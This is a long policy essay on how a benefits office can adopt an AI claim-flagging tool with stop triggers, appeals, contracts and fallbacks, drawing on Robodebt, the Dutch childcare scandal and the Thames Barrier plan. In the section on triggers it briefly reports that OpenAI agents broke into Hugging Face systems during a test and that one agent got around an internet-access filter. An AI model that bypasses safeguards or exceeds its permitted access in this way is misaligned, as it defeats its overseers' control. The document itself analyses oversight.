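Letting the tool decide becomes the best option once the office catches failures within about five and a half months. If it catches them within three months, it can expect 5.30 million instead of 3.55 million. The extra rechecks that would achieve this cost 0.5 million a year in the earlier example, so they easily pay for themselves.

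An office with a floor of −5 million would still have to refuse, because a failure that lasts three months costs 7.5 million when the tool decides. With the cost of the rechecks included, the office would have to stop the failure within about 1.8 months to stay above the floor.

The calculation also no longer holds if the harm can't be undone. Suppose half the loss from a failure happens at once, because tenants who miss one payment lose their homes. Letting the tool decide is then worth 3.80 million even if the office notices the failure on the first day, while using it only for advice is worth 3.95 million, so faster monitoring can't make automatic decisions the better choice.

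It also collapses if the office has dismantled its old procedure. Without caseworkers who can check claims, an office that switches the tool off has no way to check them. If managers keep a failing tool running for the six months it takes to hire and train new caseworkers, a failure they noticed after three months lasts nine. Letting the tool decide is then worth 2.3 million, while using it only for advice, which keeps the caseworkers in place, is worth 4.15 million.

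### Finding the assumptions that hold up a plan

So the case for automatic decisions depends on a few assumptions about detection, harm and staffing. RAND developed a method for finding such assumptions, called assumption-based planning, for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when planning for a single most likely future had become risky. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, define an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans. It matters if the plans would have to change significantly without it. In a later book, Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls these assumptions "load-bearing". The method has five steps:

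1. List the plan's load-bearing assumptions.
2. Pick out the vulnerable ones, which some plausible event could break within the period of the plan.
3. Choose signposts, observable facts that would show that an assumption is failing.
4. Take shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold.
5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Dewar explains the difference between shaping and hedging with an unreliable car and a dinner reservation. Repairing the car is shaping, and joining a club that rescues stranded drivers is hedging. For the benefits office, requiring the supplier by contract to announce updates is shaping, and keeping enough caseworkers in practice at working without flags is hedging.

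The assumptions that nobody has written down are the hardest to find. In late 2000, Dewar and his colleagues told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that its plans assumed continued economic growth. He was surprised, but agreed that the company should think about a downturn. The market fell before the company had finished doing so. The benefits office might assume, without noticing, that people whose payments stop by mistake will complain. If many of them give up instead, the number of complaints will stay flat during a failure.

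Planners can show outsiders their list of load-bearing assumptions and say these are all they could think of, which invites people to add missing ones. The tenants' group would probably spot the one about complaints. The office should also repeat the exercise when things go well, because a successful organisation tends to stop noticing old assumptions that have become part of its routines.

Signposts have to be unambiguous, and Dewar and colleagues, who were writing for an army, warn that someone may be trying to mislead the people watching the signposts. A supplier isn't an enemy, but it has a reason to define errors narrowly, so the office should count errors itself instead of relying on the supplier's dashboard.

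There is little proof that the method works. Dewar and colleagues admit that a single plan can't show whether it does unless someone follows a rival plan in parallel, and they count the method a success because planners found it useful. That is a weak test, since planners can like a method that doesn't improve their plans. But the exercise takes a small office only a few meetings, so it doesn't need much proof.

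### Adaptive pathways on the Thames

Adaptive pathways add timing to these ideas. Planners map sequences of possible moves, work out how long each would take, and note the date by which someone has to choose. The original example is the Thames Estuary 2100 plan for protecting London from tidal floods.

The Thames Barrier, a movable structure about 500 metres across, protects London from flooding. According to *Managing uncertainty in the appraisal of adaptation options*, engineers designed it to last until 2030 and to withstand a flood with a one-in-1,000 chance of happening in any year. The planners drew up four packages of actions instead of committing to one. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* charts one option on a timeline, with decision points, lead times and indicators such as how often the barrier closes each year.

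England's Environment Agency, which runs the plan, checks indicators such as the condition of the defences every five years and updates the plan every ten, as its *Taking an adaptive approach* explains. If projections of flood risk rise significantly, the agency can switch to another pathway, according to its *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021).

The first full review changed several dates, which the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists:

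| | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade defences upstream of the barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Choose what will replace or improve the barrier | By 2050 | By 2040 |
| Time to plan upgrades downstream | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Options for the barrier | Two favourites | All still open |

The two favourites lost their lead because a new economic review found that the costs and benefits of all the options had moved closer together. An agency that had committed to either favourite in 2012 would have gained little and lost the chance to reconsider.

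Keeping options open costs money. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the expected cost to 2100 at about £16.2 billion, including the cost of securing land for defences not yet built. The estimate has risen by around 50% since 2012, partly because of inflation and partly because the defences are wearing out faster than expected. The agency also plans to stop closing the barrier for smaller river floods, so that it lasts until a replacement is ready (the Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary*). Similarly, if the benefits office wants to be able to stop using flags, it has to keep paying caseworkers who can still work without them.

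Evidence that flexibility is worth its cost comes mostly from models. *Adaptive flood risk management under climate change uncertainty* applied real options, a way of valuing the right to act later, to one stretch of the estuary. Its initial results favoured flexible strategies.

The most useful lesson for other institutions is to allow for lead times. The replacement has to be working by 2070, and planning and building it is expected to take 30 years, so the agency has to choose by 2040 even though it would know more in 2060. Likewise, a trigger has to go off early enough for an institution to act before the harm reaches the limit. Suppose the benefits office will accept late payments on at most 3% of honest claims, the rate could rise by half a percentage point a month, and going back to the old procedure takes a month. The office should then set the trigger at 2.5%.

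### A sample plan for the benefits office

The office could move from shadow running to advice, and from advice to automatic action on a few steps that are easy to reverse, such as requesting a missing payslip while the payment continues. This plan covers the advice stage:

| Signpost | Trigger | Action | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags in a month on claims from people with severe disabilities | 7 or 8 | Recheck the group's previous flags within a week | Head of quality checks |
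| The same | 9 or more | Switch off flags for the group that day | Head of quality checks |
| Honest claims paid late | 2.5% in any month | Return to shadow running | Head of the office |
| Old claims with wrong flags, added to the queue as a test | Caseworkers accept more than 5 of 20 | Halve the weekly number of flags | Casework manager |
| Results on the office's own test | A change the supplier didn't announce | Return to shadow running | Contract manager |
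| Mistakes found on a monthly day without flags | A fifth fewer than before adoption | Add a second day without flags | Training manager |

The thresholds of seven and nine wrong flags a month come from a calculation. About 200 claims a month come from people with severe disabilities, and staff can count the wrong flags by rechecking only the flagged claims. Suppose the tool normally flags 2% of the 200 wrongly, or four. Chance alone will produce nine or more wrong flags in about 2% of months, which means a false alarm roughly once in four years. If an update triples the rate to 6%, the chance of reaching nine is 85% in any one month and 98% at least once in two months. A threshold of seven would detect the tripling even faster, but chance alone would also set it off more than once a year, so seven wrong flags lead only to a recheck.

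The office would take longer to catch smaller failures. If the rate only doubled, the count would reach nine in about 40% of months. If the office watched ten groups this way, it would get a false alarm about every five months. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) warns that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up.

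The office can also measure how quickly it notices a failure by staging one. A manager secretly adds wrong flags to the monitoring records, without touching any real claim, and times how long someone takes to respond. The plan also needs conditions for giving the tool more authority, or the office could stay at the advice stage out of habit. The plan might require two updates without a stop and a staged failure that staff caught within six weeks.

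### Approving updates before they exist

Under this plan, the office returns the tool to shadow running after every unannounced change. If it treated announced updates the same way, it might never finish testing one version before the next arrived. Medical-device regulators have the same problem. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to an authorised device. This process is slow for software that manufacturers keep retraining.

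Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve some changes in advance, and the FDA's guidance of December 2024 explains how this works for AI. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will make and test each one, the results each change has to achieve, and the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release changes that follow it without applying again. The manufacturer shouldn't release a change that fails its test, and a significant change that the plan doesn't cover needs a new application.

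The benefits office could write something similar into its contract. It might let the supplier retrain the tool on newer claims, provided that the new version wrongly flags no more claims than the old one in any listed group when both are tested on claims the supplier has never seen. If the supplier changed the underlying model or added a new type of output, the tool would go back to shadow running.

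This works best for changes that the supplier can describe in advance. If the tool runs on another company's general-purpose model, the supplier may not know what the next version will do differently, and passing the agreed tests will show only that the tool can still do what was tested. So the office would still need its monthly counts.

### Adjusting reliance as evidence comes in

A tool could also gain or lose influence gradually instead of at fixed triggers. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, tested this with simulated investment decisions. The final decision is a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and that of an established method:

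decision = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × established method's recommendation

The weight α runs from 0, which ignores the AI, to 1, which follows it completely. A program estimates how reliable the AI currently is and lowers α when the evidence becomes uncertain, unstable or alarming. The AI's own statements of confidence don't affect α unless something else changes too. Over 500 simulated runs for each type of AI, investments grew at these average yearly rates:

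| Simulated AI | Ignoring it | Following it fully | Adjusting α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile, then failing | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| "Perfect" | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

Adjusting α prevented most of the damage from the bad and failing AIs but gave up much of the gain from the good ones. When the AI was bad, it still did worse than ignoring the AI.

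In a separate benchmark with 100 runs per scenario, Dixon compared the adaptive method with five simpler rules. The adaptive method came first when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simple rule that pulls decisions back towards the established method did slightly better. But he scored all six on the objective that the adaptive method is designed to maximise, which gives it an advantage. When ranked by investment return relative to risk, the adaptive method only tied for first with a rule that relies on the AI when the AI is confident.

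These results come from synthetic data. Dixon also replayed real market history, but with AI outputs he had altered to make them better or worse. Markets also give much faster feedback than benefit claims do. For now, the study supports the general idea of tying reliance to checked results rather than stated confidence. The office can do that with its table of triggers, which caseworkers will also find easier to understand.

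### Whether triggers hold under pressure

A trigger is useful only if people act on it when stopping is expensive. Several of the companies that develop the most advanced AI published rules about when they would stop, so they offer a test of this.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in a new version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

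A reasonable argument for the change is that if one company stops while its rivals continue, the risk may fall very little and the more cautious company loses influence. But companies are most tempted to cut corners in a close race, and that is when the new condition removes the pledge. Anthropic may still choose to pause, but outsiders can no longer count on it. The company could make this change without breaking its rule because it had the power to rewrite the rule.

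In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause other training and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer, in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume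 training once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

These pauses show that a company can stop even under heavy commercial pressure. But both followed incidents, and the two news agencies disagree about what prompted the second pause, so an outsider would struggle to predict the next one. "Confident" is also hard to check as a condition for restarting. The September incident came about three weeks after the largest run resumed. A different run may have been involved, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI restarted too early, but a published condition would have let others judge.

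The benefits office can draw three rules from both companies. A change to a trigger should take effect only at the next yearly review, so that managers can't loosen the trigger during a crisis. The person who switches the tool off shouldn't be someone whose budget depends on it. The plan should also include conditions for switching the tool back on, such as two months of normal counts in shadow running.

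Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give some support to people who distrust precise triggers. They observe that major AI laws and frameworks allow for revision but don't specify what information would prompt it. For instance, it is unclear what the EU would need to learn before changing its list of high-risk systems. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, because detailed rules can't anticipate every contingency. The office can allow for unforeseen problems by letting managers stop the tool before it reaches a trigger, but not keep it running after it has.

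#### Triggers that others can see

Mengesha makes a different criticism of company policies. They do contain internal triggers, such as OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" risk levels, but each belongs to one company and one type of hazard. None covers a failure that crosses from one area to another, such as a cyberattack that disables the safety procedures of a biology laboratory. The companies also haven't told each other, or governments, what they would do after a trigger went off, so they might have that conversation for the first time during a crisis. (He credits the policies with firm commitments to halt, but he cites Anthropic's policy from 2023, so that point is out of date.)

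His remedy is a public registry. Companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans that state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside. The registry would look for gaps and run exercises. It could also require a bond, which an organisation would lose if it failed to act on its trigger. Nobody has tried this, and Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file plans they can't or won't carry out. Companies also have a reason to resist, since vague triggers preserve their bargaining power.

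Benefits offices have less reason to withhold information from one another, so a small version of the registry should be easier for them. If 20 offices use the same tool and get the same update on the same day, an alarm at one office is useful to the other 19. They could agree to report every stop within a day and to recheck their own flags whenever another office stops. By pooling their monthly counts, they would also detect small failures much sooner than any one office could alone.

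### Lock-in and the cost of waiting

Even a well-designed trigger fails if the office depends on the tool so much that nobody dares to turn it off. This can happen over a couple of years without anyone deciding on it. Caseworkers who rarely search for mistakes unaided get worse at it, experienced ones retire, and new ones never learn. Managers promise the savings to the finance department, which spends them. Other software starts to depend on the tool's flags.

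The monthly day without flags tests for this. It reduces efficiency somewhat, and managers will be tempted to cancel it in busy months, when they most need to know whether the office could cope. Having one branch work without the tool for a week each year would also show how long it takes to go back.

Contracts create another kind of lock-in. Suppose the tool costs £1 million a year on a yearly contract, or £800,000 a year if the office commits to five years and pays whether or not it uses the tool. If there is a 20% chance each year that the office will want to stop for good at the end of it, the expected number of years of use is:

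1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ = 3.36

The yearly contract therefore costs £3.36 million on average, and the five-year contract costs £4 million. The supplier would have to offer a discount of about 33% to make up for the lost right to leave. A long contract also gives managers a reason to explain away bad results, because stopping would make the money look wasted.

Waiting to deal with a problem can make lock-in worse. Kolt and colleagues argue that the case for intervening in a complex system can weaken over time, even as the evidence improves. Closing borders in a pandemic works best early, when little is known, and may achieve nothing once the disease is everywhere. Similarly, an office that waits for conclusive evidence that a tool is failing may get it only after the caseworkers who could have taken over its work have left.

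Waiting also costs money. With the probabilities used here, an office loses about £300,000 for each month it refuses the tool instead of using its flags as advice. If a neighbouring office will publish its first results in six months, refusing until then costs about £1.8 million. Even if those results gave perfect foresight, the office that waited would have to use them for just over six months to make up the loss. It can avoid most of that loss by using the flags as advice while it waits, provided that it signs a short contract and keeps its caseworkers.

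## Fitting the tool into a plan with staff, law, appeals and fallbacks

A benefits office can have a well-tested tool and clear rules for when to stop using it, and still harm claimants because its letters, appeals or legal powers are faulty. This happened on a large scale in Australia and the Netherlands, with systems that predate today's AI models. Official inquiries traced most of the harm to how institutions used the outputs.

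### Robodebt

Robodebt was the nickname of an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, which ran from 2015 to 2020. Before it, officials compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported with their tax records. An officer then reviewed the files that most suggested an overpayment, often asking the recipient and the employer for more information. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, explains how the scheme replaced that review with an almost fully automatic process:

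1. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records and divided it by 26 to get an average for each fortnight.
2. It compared this average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
3. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to explain the difference.
4. If the person didn't reply, or the department didn't accept the explanation, it raised a debt and added a 10% "recovery fee".
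5. The department took the money from the person's benefits or tax refund, or sent debt collectors.

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. The yearly income is A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight. The student reported everything truthfully, but the software would calculate A$500 of undeclared income for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, A$6,500 in all.

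The software did the division correctly, so a test of the code would have found no error. But the law went by what people actually earned each fortnight, and government lawyers had advised in December 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with it. The proposal that went to ministers in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem, according to the Royal Commission's findings as set out in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The National Anti-Corruption Commission itself found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the proposal, and that in 2017 another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated.

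People could appeal to a tribunal, which between 2016 and 2022 made 431 decisions that questioned averaging and about 114 that accepted it. The department didn't appeal against the adverse decisions and kept averaging. Because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, few outsiders knew about them. In 2018 someone in the department advised against a challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

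In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney (2026) counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. Carney is the law professor who ruled averaging unlawful in March 2017 as a member of the tribunal.

The simplest way to prevent this would have been to keep the old review, in which an officer could ask an employer what someone had earned in a given fortnight. Showing ministers the legal advice might also have stopped the scheme, although they could instead have changed the law to allow an inaccurate method.

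### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. It stopped their childcare benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes because of tiny mistakes. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that officials treated dual nationality as a risk factor. Parents could also come under suspicion for sending in a document late (DutchNews, 2023).

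*Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of the Dutch House of Representatives' parliamentary inquiry, blames all three branches of government. Parliament passed laws that blurred the difference between fraud and mistakes and made parents responsible for getting complicated paperwork right. Officials used risk profiles that made some groups more likely to be suspected. The administrative courts knew how devastating the results were but failed to protect people.

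| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Output | An average income for each fortnight | A risk score that singled out a family |
| Rule that acted on it | An unexplained difference became a debt | A small mistake could count as fraud and cost the whole benefit |
| Burden of proof | On the recipient | On the parent |
| Appeal | Often succeeded, but the department kept the method | Courts failed to protect parents |
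| Measure most likely to have stopped it | An officer who checked actual earnings before raising a debt | A law that limited repayment to the amount wrongly paid |

Dropping nationality from the risk profile would have made the selection fairer, but the parents officials still selected would have faced the same repayment rule. Suppose a parent received €10,000 and couldn't document €300 of it. A proportionate law would have required the parent to repay €300, no matter how the tax office had chosen the file.

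### What the two governments have changed

Australia's government accepted 56 recommendations from the Royal Commission, some only in principle, according to the official response listed by Services Australia. It has replaced the tribunal, and the anti-corruption body reports that the recommended changes to budget proposals and to dealings with the Ombudsman are in place. But the government agreed only to consider a legal framework for automated decisions, as iTnews reported in *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. According to an April 2026 opinion piece in The New Daily, neither the framework nor a body to audit such decisions existed yet.

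In the Netherlands, the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, abandoned its all-or-nothing reading of the law in October 2019. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the government now runs a public register of algorithms. But the inquiry warned in 2024 that the same thing "could happen again tomorrow" because the underlying patterns remained. It recommended easier access to legal aid and a right to personal contact with officials, among other changes. NL Times reported that three parties were unwilling to adopt the recommendations outright, and that an MP from one of them objected to building leniency into the law while real fraudsters needed tackling. The inquiry also wants the government to combat genuine fraud, but it objects to treating a late document as fraud.

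### Notice and reasons

Xavier proposes that every high-impact AI project in government have a written plan for workflow, training, rights of review, overrides and responsibility. The benefits office could start its plan with the letter it sends when a caseworker acts on a flag, since claimants can correct a mistake only if they know what the office relied on.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments use government websites to disclose where they automate decisions and to explain the process in plain language, and that they make the rules and algorithms available to independent experts. In a submission to the commission, UNSW Allens Hub (2023), a university research centre on law and technology, said that the burden of proof must stay with the decision-maker. It also called for systems that record how each decision was made, so that officials can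 give reasons.

For the benefits office, this means a letter that states the two conflicting figures, lists the documents that would settle the question and gives the phone number of someone who has the file. A claimant can't respond to a letter that says only "Our system identified a discrepancy."

The office also has to decide what happens when a claimant doesn't reply. In the earlier example, the tool and the caseworkers together objected to 240 honest claims a year. Suppose a quarter of those claimants don't answer because they are ill, have moved or are afraid to open the letter. If the office treats silence as an admission, it will penalise 60 honest people a year. A call to the employer would clear many of them.

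There is little direct evidence on which notices work best. Robodebt shows the harm that can result when people have to disprove a figure, but one failure can't show how much a better letter would have helped. The office could test this cheaply by randomly assigning people to receive one of two versions and comparing how many reply to each with the right document.

### Appeals that reach the people who run the tool

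An appeal can correct one decision, and it can also reveal that the method behind thousands of others is wrong. Robodebt's appeals corrected individual decisions fairly well. Tribunal members were independent, could see the evidence, and often reversed decisions. They questioned income averaging in 431 of the about 545 decisions that dealt with it, or 79%. They might have spotted the fault less often in a random sample of debts, because people with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal.

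There was only about one such tribunal decision for every 965 people with a false debt, so an office can't rely on individual appeals to repair a mistake that its software makes on a large scale. It has to use appeals to find the mistake, then correct every affected case, including those of people who never complained.

Kyrou describes five features of the law for the new tribunal that are meant to do this:

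- Its leaders must report systemic problems to ministers and agencies.
- A senior panel can take cases that raise a wider issue, and other members must consider its rulings in similar cases.
- A revived advisory council can investigate patterns of bad decisions.
- The tribunal can compel an agency to attend a hearing.
- It must publish decisions with significant legal or policy implications.

He is confident that, with these powers, the tribunal would have confronted Robodebt by March 2017. But he was president of the old tribunal when he said this, and the new law was still a bill. He also admits that the department could have avoided a ruling from the senior panel by settling the case. Carney is more doubtful. He thinks the reforms have restored good routes for individual complaints, but that the measures against systemic harm, though promising, are untested and mostly don't address its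 deeper causes.

In the Dutch case, ministers, officials, parliament and "even judges" helped leave parents powerless, according to DutchNews' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). An independent reviewer is little help if they believe the rule leaves them no choice. The person who hears appeals at the benefits office should have the authority to correct the facts and to reduce a penalty that is out of proportion to the mistake.

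The Royal Commission recommended that the welfare agency not recover a debt while someone disputes it, unless a law expressly allows it. If the benefits office adopted the same rule, a wrong flag would still take up some staff time, but a tenant who disputed it wouldn't lose rent money while waiting for a decision. Dishonest claimants could appeal just to delay repayment, so the office should decide appeals quickly.

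### Training

Training can teach caseworkers which mistakes the tool tends to make and what the law requires before they stop a payment. Training alone seems fairly weak, because automation bias can persist after it and the trained participants in the laboratory trial still struggled with the models. Regular feedback on caseworkers' own decisions may help more.

Legal training might have mattered more in Robodebt. The manager of the department's appeals branch told the Royal Commission that she had read neither the 2014 legal advice nor a key tribunal ruling (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). The commission recommended training for the agencies' lawyers that stresses professional independence and the duty to take account of tribunal decisions.

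Its other recommendations are that managers consult frontline staff while designing a programme and respond to what they report afterwards, and that senior officials spend some time in frontline work. A caseworker who takes twenty calls a week from students with the same complaint may notice a fault in the averaging before any analyst does, but this helps only if someone is required to respond to the caseworker's report.

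### Purchase terms

The benefits office needs a contract that covers appeals and the correction of mistakes, as well as notice of updates and a ban on training with its test claims. If a claimant appeals, the office needs to know which version of the tool produced the flag and what data it used. The supplier may regard these details as trade secrets, so the office should secure access before it signs, while it can still choose another supplier. When the contract ends, the office also needs a copy of its records in a usable format so that it keeps the evidence for correcting old decisions.

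An April 2025 US government memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, contains similar terms for federal agencies. It directs them to guard against dependence on one supplier and to bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent.

Agreements between public bodies can need as much care as contracts with suppliers. No supplier contract would have prevented Robodebt, because the faulty method came from the welfare department itself. The tax office supplied yearly income totals that were accurate for tax purposes, and the department used them to estimate people's fortnightly income. The Royal Commission recommended a legal review of the whole data exchange and better documentation of each step. The benefits office could also state in each data agreement what the data can't show.

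There is little evidence on how much such terms reduce harm. A right to the records at least lets the office reconstruct what happened. Without that right in the contract, the office would need the supplier's help.

### A named owner

Xavier argues that governments can't pass their responsibility on to suppliers, and that where responsibility is spread too thinly, institutions swing between underusing AI and experimenting without control. He hasn't tested this, but Robodebt fits his description of responsibility spread too thinly. Two departments shared the scheme, and the head of one couldn't fulfil a legal duty to consider relevant tribunal decisions because nobody told them about the adverse ones.

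The appeals manager said that a branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, which is about 33 decisions per person. The staff had other work, but the department seems to have had enough people to sort the decisions, if someone had been responsible for it. The Royal Commission recommended a system for identifying significant decisions and bringing them to senior officials.

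The manager responsible for the benefits office's tool should therefore get a fixed set of information every month, such as successful appeals grouped by reason, complaints from caseworkers and any new legal advice. The manager could still be misled, as the Ombudsman was, if all of this comes from subordinates with an interest in the tool's success. So the quality checkers and the appeals officer should also report directly to someone above the manager.

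### A rehearsed fallback

The office also needs a way to work when the tool is off. The earlier plan includes a regular day without flags, which keeps caseworkers in practice, but a longer outage can create a backlog. Suppose 960 claims arrive each week, and staff can finish 1,000 a week with the tool and 800 without it. After a two-week outage, 320 claims are waiting. Once the tool is back, the office clears only 40 more claims a week than arrive, so it needs another eight weeks to clear the backlog.

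Managers can shorten this if they decide beforehand which work to drop. For instance, they could pay repeat claims from people whose circumstances haven't changed and check a sample afterwards. A rehearsal would show whether the payment system allows this without a flag, and whether anyone on duty has permission to approve it.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of what happens without such preparation. It cites research which found that the response networks for the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19 formed only during each crisis. It also shows that preparing for one scenario isn't enough. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. The office should therefore rehearse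 several failures, including one in which the tool keeps running but produces bad flags.

An institution that stops a tool also has to investigate the right problem. In January 2017, the Australian department paused Robodebt to fix how it treated people. An official misled the Ombudsman, who concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and the department then restarted it without changing the averaging.

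### Impact assessments in Europe and America

Some governments have begun to require parts of such a plan by law. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI system. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, how it could harm those people and how staff will oversee it. They must also explain what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. Like the Act's oversight duties, this requirement won't apply to the uses listed in Annex III until December 2027.

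In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning tools whose outputs are a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people, such as access to benefits. The memorandum gave agencies a year to put minimum safeguards in place for these tools or stop using them. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, training for operators, human oversight, and human review with a chance to appeal where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing.

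An office completing either form would have to think about appeals before it bought the tool. But both forms share a weakness, because the agency that wants the tool also writes the assessment. The Australian government went ahead with Robodebt even though it already had a legal warning on file. An assessment is more likely to change a decision if outsiders can read it, so the benefits office should publish its assessment and ask the tenants' group to comment before it signs the contract.

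### Why layers fail together

With notices, reviews and appeals in place, the office has several chances to catch a wrong flag. Suppose a caseworker, a quality checker and an appeals officer each miss 10% of wrong flags. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same one with probability:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

So only one wrong flag in 1,000 gets through. But suppose half of each person's misses have the same cause, for example a wrong tax record that appears on all three screens. This cause alone lets 5% of wrong flags through all three checks. In the remaining 95% of cases, each person independently misses about 5.3%, which brings their total to 10%. The share that gets through is then:

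0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

That is about 50 in 1,000. A fourth check that used the same tax record would make almost no difference, while fixing half of the bad records would cut the number to about 25. The office should look for what the existing reviewers have in common before it adds another. The appeals officer could get earnings from the employer instead of the tax record, and decide before reading the caseworker's notes.

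The 50% is an illustration, but the office can measure its own figure with test claims. Suppose it sends 200 wrong flags through all three checks and each person misses 20. If the misses were independent, fewer than one flag would be expected to get past everyone. If ten do, about half the misses have a common cause.

Ministers, the Ombudsman and the tribunal were separate checks on Robodebt, but they had a common cause of failure because all three relied on the departments for information. The departments didn't tell ministers about the averaging, misled the Ombudsman about the legal advice, and didn't alert tribunal members to earlier rulings against the averaging.

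*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts react to one another quickly. Nobody can foresee every way failures will combine, and there is little time to respond once they do. If Perrow is right, an office can't make itself safe just by adding checks, but it can allow more time to respond. For example, a rule that no payment stops until five working days after a flag would give staff a chance to notice something strange.

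### Bottlenecks

AI can produce work faster than people can check it. For example, He and colleagues (2026) studied 802 software developers and found that pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, reached 2.09 times their baseline. Someone normally has to review each one. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%. Releases vary in size, so the two percentages aren't quite comparable, but a gap this wide suggests that much of the extra code was held up or added little to what users received.

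The same thing can happen with a benefit claim. Suppose a claim takes ten days, two for drafting letters and eight for waiting on documents and a decision. A tool that drafts ten times as fast would cut the total to 8.2 days, and even instant drafting couldn't bring it below eight. Managers who want faster payments should probably try to shorten the eight days of waiting first, perhaps by getting payslips directly from employers.

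Extra output can also make things worse. Each week, about 30 flagged claims go unchecked because caseworkers don't have time. If these claims waited in a queue, it would hold about 1,560 of them after a year, and a more sensitive tool would make it longer.

A bottleneck can protect people by limiting how many cases an office pursues. Before Robodebt, the department could raise only as many debts as its officers had time to review, so it concentrated on the strongest cases. Automation removed that limit by removing the review. The system produced 794,000 false debts over roughly four years, or about 3,800 a week, and recipients, legal advisers and the tribunal had to check them instead. An office that wants to speed up one stage should find out who will have to do the extra work, including people it doesn't employ.

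### Starting from what the office must be able to do

So far the office has started with a tool and added safeguards around it. It could instead start with what it must be able to do, then decide which of those capabilities AI should supply. Planners in defence and emergency management call this capability-based planning, and Mengesha and colleagues have adapted it to crises caused by AI.

In this method, a capability is an action that a government can apply to a target, such as containing the deployment of a model. To choose scenarios, planners ask three yes-or-no questions about each type of threat, such as whether someone intended the harm, and look for a scenario that fits each combination of answers. This guards against a narrow list like the 15 scenarios on which the US government once based its emergency planning, 12 of which involved terrorism. Raters then ask whether each capability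 would be relevant in each scenario, whether the government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They also rate its effectiveness and side effects. The method doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely a scenario is.

In a pilot, the abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule, from cautious to ambitious. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities decisive enough to stop the crisis, which favoured containing a model's deployment. If the ranking holds up, a government could start building both capabilities before it agrees on how much risk to accept. But the researchers rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, relied on their own ratings, and treat the results as tentative. They also acknowledge that their choice of scenarios implicitly weights the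 results.

The benefits office can use the same method on a much smaller scale. It might ask whether the tool is working, whether claims are surging and whether half the staff are absent. These three questions give eight futures:

| What the office must be able to do | Futures that require it | Futures in which the tool can help | What covers the rest |
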